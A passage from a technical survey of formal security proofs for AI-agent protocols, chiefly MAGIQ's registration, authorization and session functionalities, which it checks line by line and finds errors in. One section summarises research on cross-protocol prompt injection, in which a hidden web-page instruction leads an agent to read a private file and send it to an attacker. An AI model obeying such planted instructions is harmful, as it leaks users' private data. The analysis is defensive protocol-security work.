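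Avizeh and colleagues also state that they "only consider one protocol at a time", along with its participants and its functionality. This is normal practice in UC, and the composition theorem justifies it when the functionalities run independently or the analyst has declared their shared parts as global. In the printed text, all four functionalities use a list of registered agents. The authorization functionality also writes a list of permitted pairs, which the session functionalities read. The paper does not set up either list as a shared subroutine, so neither Canetti's theorem nor its global version covers the arrangement as it stands.

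This matters because authorization soundness, the property that agents interact only as their owners allow, is supposed to follow from combining the authorization and A-session functionalities. The gap looks repairable, either by merging the functionalities into one or by making the registry a global subroutine and redoing the proofs around it. The C-session proof is closer to textbook composition because C-sessions call A-sessions as ideal functionalities.

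### Failures that appear only in combination

The theorem concerns components with exact specifications, but most agent protocols are specified in prose, and developers combine them in ways that no specification describes. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what can go wrong as a result.

Their main example comes from a 2025 report by the security group Snyk Labs. An agent can use two MCP servers, one that fetches web pages and another that converts files to plain text. The user asks for a summary of a page, which contains a hidden instruction. The agent's model obeys it, reads a private file through the second server, and sends the contents to the attacker through the first. Every message in this attack is valid, and neither server has to malfunction. The attack breaks the rule that text from the web must not authorize the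 agent to read a local file and send it out, but no single component is responsible for enforcing it.

The team built AgentThread to search for such failures. It extracts requirements from a protocol's documents, with some human help, and records whether each is mandatory, recommended or missing. It then translates them into TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and possible steps. A program called TLC explores sequences of up to twelve operations and reports the shortest one that breaks a given rule. AgentThread replays that sequence on real software where possible.

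The team applied eleven checks to each of five protocols: MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Client Protocol. Of the 55 checks, 35 failed at the specification level, 10 passed, and 10 did not apply or were not run. Using 80 implementation tests, the team confirmed 12 of the 35 failures in software. Many of the failures violate no written requirement, because the rule came from the team's own list and the specification did not address it. But MCP clearly violates a requirement in its own specification, which says servers must sanitize tool output. Five malicious instructions passed through MCP's standard software kit unchanged.

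The team modelled eight pairings of protocols and checked 43 security rules, of which 30 failed. For instance, when MCP output feeds an A2A agent that coordinates others, a malicious tool result can lead to an agent receiving more authority than it was originally granted, with no complete record of how this happened. Strong identity checks did not prevent such problems. The Agent Network Protocol verifies identities cryptographically, but three of four rules failed in each of its pairings with MCP and A2A.

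The evidence for these 30 failures comes mostly from models. Only nine of the study's 80 tests concerned combinations, and they covered two of the eight pairings. Four of those nine inspected source code instead of running an attack. The study therefore shows that the specifications permit these failures, but it does not measure how often they occur in deployed systems. It used version 0.3.25 of A2A's software kit and MCP's November 2025 specification, so some findings may not apply to A2A 1.0 or to the July 2026 version of MCP, which has no sessions.

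### What the theorem would exclude

The composition theorem alone would rule out none of the 30 failures. Zheng and colleagues assume secure transport and let each protocol do anything its specification permits, so the failures do not depend on weak cryptography. In the web-page example, we could replace the two servers with ideal functionalities that return exactly the requested page and the requested file, and the agent would still follow the hidden instruction. The theorem guarantees that real servers are no worse than these ideal ones, so it does not rule out an attack that works even with the ideal ones.

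A UC proof could still expose the attack if a functionality for the whole agent included the missing rule. This functionality, G_agent, might release a file to the network only after the user has approved both the file and its destination. An environment that supplies the malicious page and watches the attacker's address would see the file arrive in the hybrid-model execution but never in the ideal one. The proof that the agent realizes G_agent would therefore fail, and the designer would have to add an approval step that the model cannot bypass. If the proof then succeeded, the composition theorem would preserve the guarantee when the ideal servers are replaced by any servers that realize them.

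Some of the other failures are easier to formalize in these terms. A2A's specification sets no limit on how an agent passes on permissions. A functionality could require that no agent pass on more permissions than it received, and a protocol that realized this functionality would enforce the limit even when a malicious MCP result had prompted the delegation. The agent could still misuse permissions it properly holds. MCP's sanitization rule is harder to formalize, because a proof would need an exact definition of harmless text, and it is hard to see what that would be.

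Differences between protocols also cause problems. MCP and the Agent Communication Protocol handle user consent differently, and the software that connects them resolves the difference without reporting it. The theorem allows π to replace F only when both offer the same interface to the caller, so a connector that translates between two notions of consent is part of ρ and needs its own proof.

AgentThread can find a broken rule without a full functionality or a simulator, so it is much easier to apply to protocols that change every few months. But a passing result applies only to small models of one or two protocols, while a UC proof covers any polynomial number of sessions running alongside arbitrary other programs. Both methods need someone to state the rule first. Zheng and colleagues found that no protocol in their study is responsible for the software connecting it to others, so whoever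 builds the agent would probably have to write G_agent.

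## Ideal functionalities for registration and authorization

A proof that agents contact each other only with permission must start from a program that defines permission. Avizeh and colleagues divide this program into three functionalities. The first holds public keys, the second registers owners, agents and the owners' rules, and the third decides whether one agent may open a session with another. All three are short enough to read line by line, and in several places the printed programs behave differently from the protocol.

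### Public keys and the register

Avizeh and colleagues take the certificate functionality, F_CA, from Canetti's work on signatures. Each instance serves one identity and has that identity's name as its session identifier.

1. When party P submits a value v, send v to the attacker. Once the attacker approves, record (P, v), provided that the session identifier is P's own name and P has not registered before.
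2. When any party asks for the value, tell the attacker who is asking. Once the attacker approves, hand over the recorded value, or an empty answer if there is none.

Under F_CA, the attacker learns every public key and who looks it up, and it can delay registration and lookup forever. It can't register a key in Alice's name or give Bob a false one. F_CA works like a public notice board and doesn't check whether Alice holds the matching secret key.

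F_CA stores only one value per name, so it does not quite fit MAGIQ, which gives each user one key pair for signing and another for TLS. The simulator in the printed proof stores both public keys under the user's name, but F_CA would ignore the second. A user could avoid this by registering both keys together as a single value.

The registration functionality, F_Reg, starts with a list of recognised Providers.

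1. **Register an owner.** Alice submits a password and the name of a Provider. If the Provider is on the list and Alice is new, tell the attacker both names. When the attacker approves, store the entry.
2. **Register an agent.** Alice submits the agent's name and attributes, her password and the Provider. If the password is right and the agent is new, tell the attacker the names of Alice and the agent. When the attacker approves, store the entry.
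3. **Set a policy.** Alice submits her password and a contact policy for one of her agents. If she and the agent are registered, tell the attacker only that Alice has called, and store the policy in place of any earlier one.

The attacker learns which agents exist but not what their policies contain, or even which agent a policy concerns. This is roughly what an eavesdropper would learn from an encrypted connection between Alice and the Provider.

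F_Reg sets a policy without waiting for the attacker's approval, although a real policy update presumably crosses a network that the attacker controls. An environment can make Alice withdraw her agent's permission to contact Bob's, tell the attacker to hold back the update, and then have her agent request contact. The real Provider still has the old policy and allows the contact, while the ideal one refuses it. F_Reg could wait for approval here too, which would make it explicit that a withdrawal takes effect only when it reaches the Provider.

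F_Reg also returns nothing to Alice, whereas in the protocol she receives a confirmation and the Provider's signature on her agent's details. In the printed proof, the simulator sends her both, but in an ideal execution an honest party's outputs must come from the functionality. Usually, the simulator supplies the signature and the functionality passes it on, as in Canetti's signature functionality.

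### From a policy to a signed token

A contact policy is a list of rules, each with a direction, a pattern of agent names and a maximum number of sessions. An agent's name combines its owner's identifier with a name for the agent, as in alice@company.com:email-agent. In an example from Avizeh and colleagues, one rule lets an email agent accept contact from email agents at company.com up to 10 times, and another lets it initiate contact with them up to 20 times.

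Suppose Alice and Bob both work at this company and use these rules. Alice's agent may initiate 20 sessions with Bob's, but Bob's will accept only 10, so the limit is the smaller number, 10. If Bob adds a rule that allows alice@company.com:email-agent only 2 sessions, the more specific rule takes precedence and the limit falls to 2. If Bob had no matching rule, his budget for Alice's agent would be −1, which lets the Provider distinguish a pair that was never allowed from one that has used up its sessions.

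The Provider keeps a separate counter for each pair of agents, so a limit attached to a pattern applies separately to each agent that matches it. If 500 colleagues have email agents, the rule allowing 10 contacts lets them open a total of 5,000 sessions with Bob's agent. The policies in F_Reg name individual agents and contain no patterns, so the proof doesn't cover errors in how the Provider matches patterns or chooses the most specific rule.

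When Alice's agent wants to contact Bob's, the protocol runs as follows.

1. Alice's agent sends the Provider its own name and the name of Bob's agent.
2. The Provider checks that both policies allow the contact. If the pair is new, it creates a counter that starts at the smaller of the two budgets.
3. If the counter is above zero, the Provider returns the network address, keys and certificates of Bob's agent, along with Bob's signatures on them. It adds a token, which is its own signature on all this information, the name and key of Alice's agent, and a fresh random value called a nonce.
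4. The Provider reduces the counter by one.
5. Alice's agent checks Bob's certificate, his two signatures and the Provider's signature.

Alice's agent later shows the token to Bob's agent, which keeps a record of nonces so that nobody can use a token twice.

The text is inconsistent about what the token contains. The main description includes the name and key of Alice's agent, but an appendix and the formula Bob's agent uses to check the signature both leave them out. With the shorter token, a corrupted agent that Bob allows could pass its token to a corrupted agent he has excluded, and nothing in the token would reveal the switch. MAGIQ's session functionality checks whether the exact pair of agents is in a list of permitted pairs, so an environment could detect this attack, and the protocol can meet the specification only with the longer token.

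### A counter that never refuses

The authorization functionality, F_A-auth, holds the register with its policies, a set of counters and the list of permitted pairs. When agent A requests permission to contact agent A′, the functionality does the following.

1. Check that both agents are on the register.
2. Check that both policies allow the pair.
3. Find the pair's counter, which starts at B, the smaller of the two budgets.
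4. Check that the counter is at most B.
5. If so, reduce the counter by one, send "allowed" with both names to A, the Provider and the attacker, and add the pair to the permitted list.

The check in step 4 can never fail, because the counter starts at B and only goes down. The real Provider instead requires the counter to be above zero. The following environment exploits the difference.

1. Register Alice, Bob and their agents, with policies that give a budget of B = 2. Corrupt nobody.
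2. Make Alice's agent request permission to contact Bob's three times, and tell the attacker to deliver every message.
3. Output 1 if the third request succeeds, and 0 otherwise.

| Request | Counter beforehand | Real Provider (requires counter > 0) | Printed functionality (requires counter ≤ 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | Allows | Allows |
| Second | 1 | Allows | Allows |
| Third | 0 | Refuses | Allows |

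The environment always outputs 0 in the real execution and 1 in the ideal one, so it distinguishes them perfectly without breaking any cryptography. No simulator can prevent this, because F_A-auth answers without waiting for approval. Even a simulator that could block answers could not determine when to do so, because F_Reg hides the budgets. If the environment chose B = 2 or B = 3 at random, the simulator would have to guess whether to block the third request and would be wrong half the time.

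Replacing "at most B" with "above zero" in step 4 fixes the error. After k permissions the counter is B − k, so F_A-auth grants another only if k is less than B. No pair can therefore receive more than B permissions.

The error is very probably a slip in writing. MAGIQ's session functionalities count upwards and compare the result with a maximum, and F_A-auth seems to apply the same test to a counter that runs down. Elsewhere in the proof, Avizeh and colleagues have the simulator check that the agents have "enough" budget left, which is clearly what they intended. The protocol is safe on this point because the real Provider is stricter than the specification. But the theorem guarantees no limit on sessions, because the printed functionality contains none, and a Provider that never counted would match that functionality better than the real one does.

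Repairing the counter limits the number of permissions but not the number of sessions in the ideal execution. The session functionality checks that a pair is on the permitted list but never removes the entry, so a single permission allows any number of sessions. A token in the real protocol works only once. To match this, the functionalities would have to mark each permission as used when a session begins.

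F_A-auth also does nothing when it refuses a request, whereas the real Provider sends a failure message. The attacker can observe this message's length and timing, so F_A-auth should at least notify the simulator that an agent has made a request. When it grants a request, F_A-auth gives the attacker both agents' names, which is more than an eavesdropper should learn from an encrypted connection. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the protocol hides who contacts whom, although this leak doesn't invalidate the proof.

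### Checking a functionality before relying on it

Proving theorems about the functionality itself, before proving anything about the protocol, can catch errors like the one in the counter. *PRETTINESS* (Vakarjuk and Pankova, 2026) does this for a system of digital credentials such as driving licences. An issuer signs a credential, a server stores it in encrypted form, and the holder shows selected attributes to a "relying party", such as an organisation that controls access to a building. One of the theorems about the functionality is that a relying party never accepts an unissued or revoked credential. The corresponding theorem for F_A-auth would be that no pair receives more than B permissions, and trying to prove it would have exposed the faulty line.

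However, such a theorem can still have gaps. When an honest holder creates a presentation, the printed PRETTINESS functionality checks that nobody has revoked the credential. When the holder later submits the presentation to a relying party, the functionality only checks that it created this presentation earlier. If the issuer revokes a driving licence between the two steps, the relying party still accepts the presentation, contrary to the theorem. The proof relies on the first check and doesn't account for revocation after it. The functionality already checks for revocation at the second step when the holder is corrupted, so the fix is to do the same for honest holders.

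Chari, Jutla and Roy (2011), in *Universally Composable Security Analysis of OAuth v2.0*, suggest another way to check a low-level functionality that is too intricate to judge by reading it. The designer uses it to build a protocol with a clearer goal and tries to prove that protocol secure. For MAGIQ, the goal might be that Bob's agent takes part in at most B sessions with Alice's. The proof would fail because of the counter. Once the counter was fixed, the proof would fail again because nothing uses up the permissions.

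### Dishonest Providers and withdrawn permissions

F_Reg and F_A-auth give the attacker no way to corrupt the Provider, so they don't specify what should remain secure if it is dishonest. In the protocol, a dishonest Provider could not replace the key of Bob's agent with its own, because Bob signs his agent's key and the certificate authority certifies Bob's own key. But only the Provider checks the contact lists, and Bob's agent accepts the Provider's token as evidence of permission, so a dishonest Provider could authorize anyone to contact that agent. A more informative functionality would let a corrupted Provider add pairs to the permitted list but not change registered keys.

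Vakarjuk and Pankova model an attacker who can corrupt the storage server, and they specify what each combination of corrupted parties would learn. A corrupted server alone learns which kinds of attributes a holder requests, but not their values or which credential the holder later presents. If the server colludes with a relying party, the two can also tell when someone revokes a credential that this relying party has seen. An issuer and a relying party together can learn every attribute in a presented credential, including those the holder chose not to show.

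Their one restriction on the server is that it will not cheat if the party revoking a credential and the relying party could together prove the cheating to a third party. They consider this reasonable for an institution that cares about its reputation. The restriction still allows more misbehaviour than MAGIQ's assumption that the Provider always follows the protocol.

Their functionality also has an explicit revocation operation. Either the holder or the issuer can revoke a credential, and the holder can do so without contacting the issuer. After revocation, the holder can't create new presentations from the credential.

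MAGIQ's functionalities offer much less to an owner whose circumstances change. F_CA never replaces the first value it receives, so if Alice loses the laptop that holds her signing key, she can't register a new key under the same name. F_Reg lets her change a contact policy but not remove an agent. Users can set a new session budget at any time, but Avizeh and colleagues do not explain what happens to a running counter. If Bob raises his limit from 2 to 5 after Alice's agent has used both its sessions, F_A-auth as printed keeps the old counter. With the repaired check, it would refuse a third session despite the new limit.

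Tokens cause a further difficulty because they do not expire. Suppose the Provider issues a token on Monday and Bob removes Alice's agent from his policy on Tuesday. If Alice's agent has not yet used the token, it can still open a session on Wednesday. The permitted list also keeps Monday's entry, so the specification allows the session and the proof would not reveal the problem. Adding a revocation operation to F_A-auth would require changing the protocol too. Either Bob's agent would have to check with the Provider before accepting a token, or the Provider would have to issue short-lived tokens, which could still be used briefly after Bob withdrew permission.

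### Permission to contact and authority to act

F_A-auth determines whether Alice's agent may open a session with Bob's, but not what her agent may request once the session is open. Zhou and Zhang credit SAGA, MAGIQ's predecessor, with distinguishing these two kinds of permission. A specification that covers only the first leaves other software to authorize requests within the session.

Bu (2026) argues in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* that protocol designers often blur such distinctions. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper of the body that develops internet standards, and has no official standing. Bu writes that "a session identifier does not by itself prove delegated authority", and lists ten classes of claim that an agent protocol might make. For each claim it relies on, a protocol should specify what carries it, who verifies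 it, what it is tied to, how the verifier knows it is still current, and what happens if verification fails.

Most of these questions have answers in MAGIQ when the claim is that Alice's agent may contact Bob's. The Provider's signature carries the claim, Bob's agent verifies it, and the names and keys tie it to the two agents. The nonce prevents reuse but doesn't show that Bob still agrees. The token contains nothing about the scope of delegated authority, which is another of Bu's classes.

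This matters when a third agent is involved. Suppose Bob's agent asks Carol's travel agent to book a room for the meeting with Alice. The Provider checks that Alice's agent may contact Bob's and that Bob's may contact Carol's. Both checks can pass even though Alice never agreed to let Carol's agent see her calendar, and F_A-auth has no input that would let her forbid it. Avizeh and colleagues treat a responding agent's dealings with other agents as part of its internal computation and limit their analysis of C-sessions to one hop because longer chains would make it very complex.

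A functionality for delegation would have to store more than pairs. Each permission would need a scope, such as "may see free times on Tuesday", and a record of the earlier permission it came from. The functionality would block Bob's agent from granting Carol's agent anything beyond that scope. It would also need a rule for withdrawal, so that if Alice withdraws her permission from Bob's agent, Carol's agent loses whatever it received through Bob's, but perhaps keeps what Alice granted it separately. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that follows this principle by letting an agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains valid. Researchers have analysed some delegation protocols for agents with other proof methods, but MAGIQ's functionalities cover only direct contact.

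### Delegation in OAuth

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used protocol that lets a person give one online service limited access to an account at another without sharing the password. Chari and colleagues analyzed it in the UC framework long before AI agents needed anything similar. In their example, a tax service, TurboTax, needs temporary access to an account at a broker, Charles Schwab. The version of OAuth they study has three main steps.

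1. The user logs in at the broker and approves access for the tax service.
2. The broker sends an authorization code to the tax service through the user's browser.
3. The tax service presents the code to the broker and receives an access token.

Chari and colleagues conclude that in the last step the broker must check that the service presenting the code has the same public key as the one the user approved. Otherwise, a different service that obtained the code could use it. MAGIQ's token includes the initiator's name and key for the same reason. Chari and colleagues say the check matters only if the tax service has its own login for the user, as it usually does. In that case, the user must also log in again whenever a new secure connection to the tax service replaces an expired one, since the new connection alone doesn't show that the same person is at the other end.

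Their functionality also accounts for weak passwords. If an attacker guesses the user's password at the broker and has corrupted a registered service, the functionality gives the attacker the user's data, because no protocol of this kind could prevent that leak. F_Reg stores a password for each owner but does not account for an attacker guessing it.

The functionalities also differ in how they handle session identifiers. UC definitions usually assume that the parties have already agreed on one, but a real protocol may need extra messages to do this. Chari and colleagues designed their functionality to work without prior agreement so that it would fit the messages in the OAuth standard. MAGIQ's functionalities take the session identifier as an input. The two agents need it to check each other's hash chains, but none of the session messages in the printed protocol includes it.

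The OAuth proof covers one mode of the protocol, with added requirements such as a TLS-like connection for the tax service as well as the broker. Five years later, Fett and colleagues found four vulnerabilities in the standard (*A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, 2016). The groups responsible for OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on it, confirmed the attacks. Fett and colleagues proposed fixes and proved the corrected protocol secure in their model. They also point out that earlier formal models had left out many features of the web. A functionality for authorization can be correct and still miss attacks that depend on how browsers and websites behave.

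MAGIQ may inherit some of this risk. When Alice registers, the Provider confirms her real-world identity through an outside service. Avizeh and colleagues suggest OpenID Connect for this, but their hybrid model has no functionality for the service, and F_Reg assumes that a request attributed to Alice comes from her.

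## Ideal functionalities for a session between two agents

Once the Provider has allowed Alice's calendar agent to contact Bob's, the two can open an A-session and exchange task messages within the limits their owners have set. Avizeh and colleagues specify this session with the functionality F_Ases. The session protocol runs over post-quantum TLS, which the proof represents with an older functionality for secure channels.

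### The secure channel

*Universally Composable Security Analysis of TLS* (Gajek, Manulis et al., 2008) proves that TLS realizes F_SCS, a functionality for secure communication sessions.

1. The initiator opens a session, with or without giving its name, and the responder joins under its own name. Tell the attacker about both.
2. If the initiator gave no name and nobody has sent a message yet, let the attacker take the initiator's place.
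3. When one party sends a message m, give the attacker the leakage ℓ(m). Deliver m to the other party when the attacker allows it.
4. If the sender is corrupted, also show the attacker m and let it substitute another message before delivery. The substitute may not carry an honest party's name.

A leakage function such as ℓ specifies what the attacker learns about data that otherwise stays secret. For TLS, the attacker learns the message's length, its source and destination, and any error messages. Step 2 describes ordinary web browsing, where only the site proves its identity. Step 2 never applies to MAGIQ because MAGIQ always authenticates both ends.

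Gajek and colleagues divided TLS at the master secret, from which it derives its session keys. They could not first prove that the handshake produces an ideal session key and then build the channel from that key, because the handshake ends with messages encrypted under the session keys. An environment that receives a session key as output can try it on those messages. It can then distinguish the real execution, where the key decrypts them, from the ideal one, where the functionality chose the key at random.

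F_SCS delivers each message at most once but lets the attacker choose the order. Gajek and colleagues leave ordering to the environment, which they assume puts a sequence number into every message. The simplified protocol in their proof has no counter either, so as printed it would accept a replayed ciphertext and deliver the contents twice, just as the first refund protocol paid Carol twice. Real TLS prevents this with a counter. MAGIQ still needs its own ordering because one A-session can span several TLS connections.

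The 2008 proof follows TLS 1.1, with keys from Diffie–Hellman or RSA. *A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol* (Dowling, Fischlin and colleagues, 2021) covers the current version with Diffie–Hellman, using game-based definitions. The two sides play symmetrical roles in Diffie–Hellman, but in its post-quantum replacement, ML-KEM, one side encapsulates a key for the other. An Internet-Draft, *Potential Risks of Standalone ML-KEM* (2026), argues that existing computer-assisted proofs of TLS rely on this symmetry, so ML-KEM on its own needs a new proof. MAGIQ's prototype combines ML-KEM with a classical exchange, so the draft's objection applies to it less directly, but neither the 2008 nor the 2021 analysis covers that combination.

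### Opening an A-session

The A-session protocol begins with its own handshake, inside the TLS channel.

1. Alice's agent picks a random value r₁ and builds a hash chain whose length is its message budget. Alice's software signs the last value of the chain together with the length.
2. Alice's agent sends r₁, its identity details, its message and time budgets, and the last two values of the chain. It signs all this with its own key and attaches Alice's signature and the Provider's authorization token.
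3. Bob's agent checks the token and the signatures, and checks that hashing the second-last value gives the last one.
4. Bob's agent picks a random value r₂, builds its own chain and obtains Bob's signature on the end of it. It computes the session key k = H(r₁, r₂).
5. Bob's agent replies with r₂, its budgets, the last two values of its chain and the latest value it received from Alice's agent. It adds an HMAC tag computed with k, and Bob's signature.

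After that, requests and responses alternate. Each message contains its text, the next value from the sender's chain, the latest value from the other agent's chain and a tag under k. Releasing a chain value uses one unit of the sender's budget. If an attacker replays an old request, even over a new TLS connection, Bob's agent rejects it because it contains an outdated value from that agent's own chain. If the attacker changes the text, the tag no longer matches.

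The session ends when the agents finish the task, a chain runs out or the time expires. The secrecy of k depends on TLS, because both random values travel through the channel. Avizeh and colleagues do not prove that past session keys stay safe if someone later steals an agent's long-term keys, and they leave that proof to future work.

### A chain of length four

Suppose Alice's agent has a message budget of 4 for its session with Bob's. It starts from a seed ρ₀ and computes

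ρ_j = H(ρ_(j−1), j, session identifier, name of Bob's agent), for j = 1, 2, 3, 4.

Alice signs ρ₄ and the number 4. Her agent then releases the values in reverse order. Anyone can check a released value by hashing it, but a good hash function makes it infeasible to compute the next value from those already released.

To calculate a chain by hand, we can replace H with the remainder of x² + j + s + p on division by 101, where x is the previous value, j is the step number, s is the session and p is the other agent. This function offers no security, but the chain is built the same way. If the session is 7, Bob's agent is 20 and the seed is 5, the chain is 5, 53, 10, 29, 64, and Alice signs (64, 4).

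| Message from Alice's agent | Value released | Check by Bob's agent | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | 29 | 29² + 4 + 7 + 20 leaves 64 | 3 |
| First request | 10 | 10² + 3 + 7 + 20 leaves 29 | 2 |
| Second request | 53 | 53² + 2 + 7 + 20 leaves 10 | 1 |
| Third request | 5 | 5² + 1 + 7 + 20 leaves 53 | 0 |

The handshake uses one value, so a budget of 4 leaves enough for only three later requests. The printed opening message contains no request, but one version of the reply includes a first response, so it is unclear whether the handshake should include part of the task.

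Suppose an attacker controls Alice's agent and reuses the same signed chain with Carol's agent, which has the number 30. Carol's agent calculates 29² + 4 + 7 + 30, which leaves 74 instead of 64, and refuses. If Alice's agent tries the chain again with Bob's agent in session 8, the result is 65, and Bob's agent refuses. If the calculation didn't include the session and the name, Alice's signature on (64, 4) would be valid everywhere, and her agent could spend its budget of 4 again with each of a hundred other agents.

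Putting the session and the name into the last link alone would prevent this reuse, since the last value is the one Alice signs. Repeating them in every link also means that an attacker trying to work backwards by guessing inputs can test each guess against only one session and one peer, rather than thousands of chains at once. The position j marks where the chain ends. No link is numbered 0, so the agent can't produce a fifth value that passes the check.

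Hash chains for counting come from a 1996 micropayment scheme by Rivest and Shamir. A customer released one value per payment, and the merchant later redeemed the last value received as evidence of the total. MAGIQ has no redemption step. If Bob's agent is honest, it could enforce Alice's limit by counting messages against a number she had signed for that session and peer. A chain could also give someone outside the session evidence of how many messages her agent had sent, but only if no other agent can compute the values.

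### Is the seed secret?

In the printed protocol, the seed for Alice's agent is PRF(session identifier, Alice's agent, Bob's agent, 0), where 0 is the chain number. A pseudorandom function needs a secret key, but this formula has none. Bob's agent has all four inputs, so it can compute the seed and then the whole chain before Alice's agent sends its first request.

The paper may have left out the key as shorthand, but other parts of it suggest otherwise. When the budget runs out, Bob's agent recomputes the seed and compares it with the last value released, which it could not do without the key. The security theorem also models the PRF as a random oracle, which anyone can query. A secret session identifier would hide the seed from outsiders but not from Bob's agent, which needs the identifier to check each link.

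This problem does not break the message limits. A corrupted agent knows its own chain anyway, and an outsider who computed the chain could not produce valid tags without the session key. The problem does affect evidence, because after a single message Bob's agent could show an arbitrator all the values and claim that Alice's agent had used up its budget. The simplest repair is to pick the seed at random and drop the final comparison, which the position numbers make unnecessary. Alternatively, the agent could use a fresh secret key for each chain and reveal it at the end.

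### The A-session functionality

F_Ases has access to the register of agents, the list of permitted pairs and the global clock. Q_I and Δ_I denote the initiator's message and time budgets, and Q_R and Δ_R denote the responder's.

1. **Policies.** Store the message and time budgets that the owners supply. If an agent is corrupted, let the attacker replace its policy.
2. **Task.** When the initiator submits a task, run the initiator's code to find out which agent to contact and what to ask first. Check that both agents are on the register.
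3. **Limits.** Set Q = min(Q_I, Q_R) and Δ = min(Δ_I, Δ_R). Read the time τ, set the expiry time to τ + Δ and start a counter.
4. **Request.** Check that the pair has permission, that the counter is at most Q and that the expiry time has not passed. Add one to the counter. Run the responder's code to get a response, and send the attacker the leakage about it.
5. **Response.** Check the counter and the time again, and add one to the counter. Run the initiator's code on the response. If this gives a final result, output it and stop. Otherwise, send the attacker the leakage about the new request and go back to step 4.
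6. **Aborts.** If a check on the counter or the time fails, abort and inform the attacker. If the attacker orders an abort, abort and output the name of the corrupted agent.

For example, if Alice allows 4 messages and 5 minutes, Bob allows 10 messages and 3 minutes, and the session starts at noon, then Q is 4 and the session expires at 12:03. In the protocol, each agent computes its own expiry time during the handshake, so the two times can differ by however long the first message takes to arrive.

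When both agents are honest, the leakage consists of details that encryption can't hide, such as message lengths and execution times. When one is corrupted, the leakage also includes the budgets, because the agents exchange them in the handshake. The description doesn't mention the text of messages sent to a corrupted agent, even though that agent reads them in the real execution. F_Ases should hand over that text, as F_SCS does.

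The session identifier also leaks information about the task. In F_Ases it includes a hash of the task, which the attacker can compare with the hashes of likely tasks. This would reveal a task like "arrange a meeting with Bob", though a long and unusual one would stay secret. Avizeh and colleagues claim confidentiality for the messages, not the task, so the leak doesn't contradict their claim. Hashing the task together with a random value would fix it.

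### Why the functionality runs the task

F_SCS delivers each message when a party sends it, while F_Ases takes in a whole task and runs both agents' code itself. Avizeh and colleagues design F_Ases this way because the number of messages depends on the task, and an eavesdropper in the real execution can count the encrypted messages. The simulator has to show the environment the same number, but it is not given an honest initiator's task. F_Ases runs the task and reports the leakage round by round, which signals to the simulator when to show another message. Avizeh and colleagues borrow this method from earlier work on delegated computation and fair exchange.

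The problem arises only because F_Ases includes the task in the session. F_Ases could instead accept each request and response as a separate input and report its length, as F_SCS does, and the simulator would again learn about each message when it occurred. The language models would then belong to the environment or to a larger protocol that calls F_Ases. F_Ases would no longer specify that the result comes from carrying out the task, but it would still specify who may send messages, how many they may send, and that the messages arrive unaltered. These are the properties that signatures, tags and hash chains can enforce.

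Running the agents' code inside F_Ases also makes the specification harder to interpret. Avizeh and colleagues explain that F_Ases generates all requests and responses internally, so nobody can modify or inject them. But a corrupted agent doesn't follow its original code, so F_Ases needs some way to accept the messages the attacker chooses for it. The printed program refers to receiving requests and responses from the agents, which may be meant for this purpose. A separate concern is that an honest agent whose model obeys instructions planted in a message will also obey them inside F_Ases.

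### Which limits hold when an agent is corrupted

Avizeh and colleagues claim that the system enforces a session's limits as long as at least one of the two agents is honest.

| Honest agents | Message limit claimed | Time limit claimed | Limits guaranteed by F_Ases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Smaller of the two budgets | Smaller of the two budgets | The smaller budgets, apart from the counting problem discussed below |
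| One | Smaller of the two budgets | Honest agent's budget | The honest agent's budgets only |
| Neither | None | None | None |

The claimed message and time limits differ because the owners sign only the message budget. Alice signs the length of her agent's chain, so Bob's agent can enforce her message budget even if Alice's agent is corrupted. Her agent states her time budget in the opening message, and a corrupted agent can state any value. Bob's agent can then enforce only Bob's own time limit. If both agents are corrupted, they can ignore the protocol and talk as much as they want.

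F_Ases guarantees less than the claim when only one agent is honest. Suppose Alice's message budget is 4, Bob's is 10, and Alice's agent is corrupted. Step 1 lets the attacker replace Alice's policy, including her budget. If the attacker raises it to 1,000, Q becomes min(1,000, 10) = 10. The theorem therefore guarantees only that Alice's agent stays within Bob's limit, and a protocol in which Bob's agent ignored Alice's signature would also meet this part of the specification. Yet one of MAGIQ's main purposes is to let owners limit their agents even when those agents are corrupted.

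The printed simulator never fully uses this freedom. It replaces the policy with the budget in the agent's opening message, then checks the owner's signature for that budget. So the protocol probably gives more protection than the functionality requires. The specification would match the claim if it let the attacker replace the time budget freely but only lower the message budget.

Such a repair would also have to specify how Alice's software decides what to sign. In the printed protocol, her agent sends the software only the last value of the chain, which looks random and does not identify the session or peer. A corrupted agent could ask for a second signature and try to use another chain in the same session, since the protocol numbers the chains and allows more than one. To enforce her policy, Alice's trusted signing software would have to learn which session and peer each chain is for,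 or keep a strict count of what it signs.

### One counter for two chains

MAGIQ's message budget limits each agent separately. If both agents have a budget of 4, the protocol builds two chains of length 4, and each agent uses its own. Since requests and responses alternate, the shorter chain limits the number of exchanges. F_Ases, however, has a single counter that goes up by one with every request and every response. The printed program does not give the counter's starting value, but F_Ases doesn't match the protocol whether the counter starts at 0 or at 1.

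| Both budgets are 4 | Requests accepted | Responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol, if the handshake carries no part of the task | 3 | 3 |
| Protocol, if the handshake carries the first request and response | 4 | 4 |
| F_Ases, with the counter starting at 0 | 3 | 2 |
| F_Ases, with the counter starting at 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the counter starts at 0, F_Ases accepts five messages instead of four, because it checks that the counter is at most 4 before adding one. The session aborts on the third response because the counter is then 5.

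An environment can use this to distinguish the executions without corrupting anybody.

1. Register Alice, Bob and their agents, permit the contact, and set both message budgets to 4, with plenty of time.
2. Give Alice's agent a program that proposes Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Give Bob's agent a program that accepts only Thursday.
3. Start the task and tell the attacker to deliver every message.
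4. Output 1 if Alice's agent reports a meeting on Thursday, and 0 otherwise.

In the real execution, the agents agree on Thursday and the environment outputs 1. In the ideal execution, F_Ases aborts before Alice's agent can process the third response, so the environment outputs 0. No simulator can prevent this, because F_Ases applies the limit itself and lets the attacker change only the budgets of corrupted agents.

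The discrepancy remains even if the budget in the printed text is read as a total for the whole session, because the protocol would then break the limit by allowing six or eight messages on a budget of 4. This looks like a drafting error, since the functionality for C-sessions already counts requests and responses largely on separate counters. F_Ases could do the same, provided it also specified whether the handshake uses a unit of the budget.

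### Evidence of who sent what

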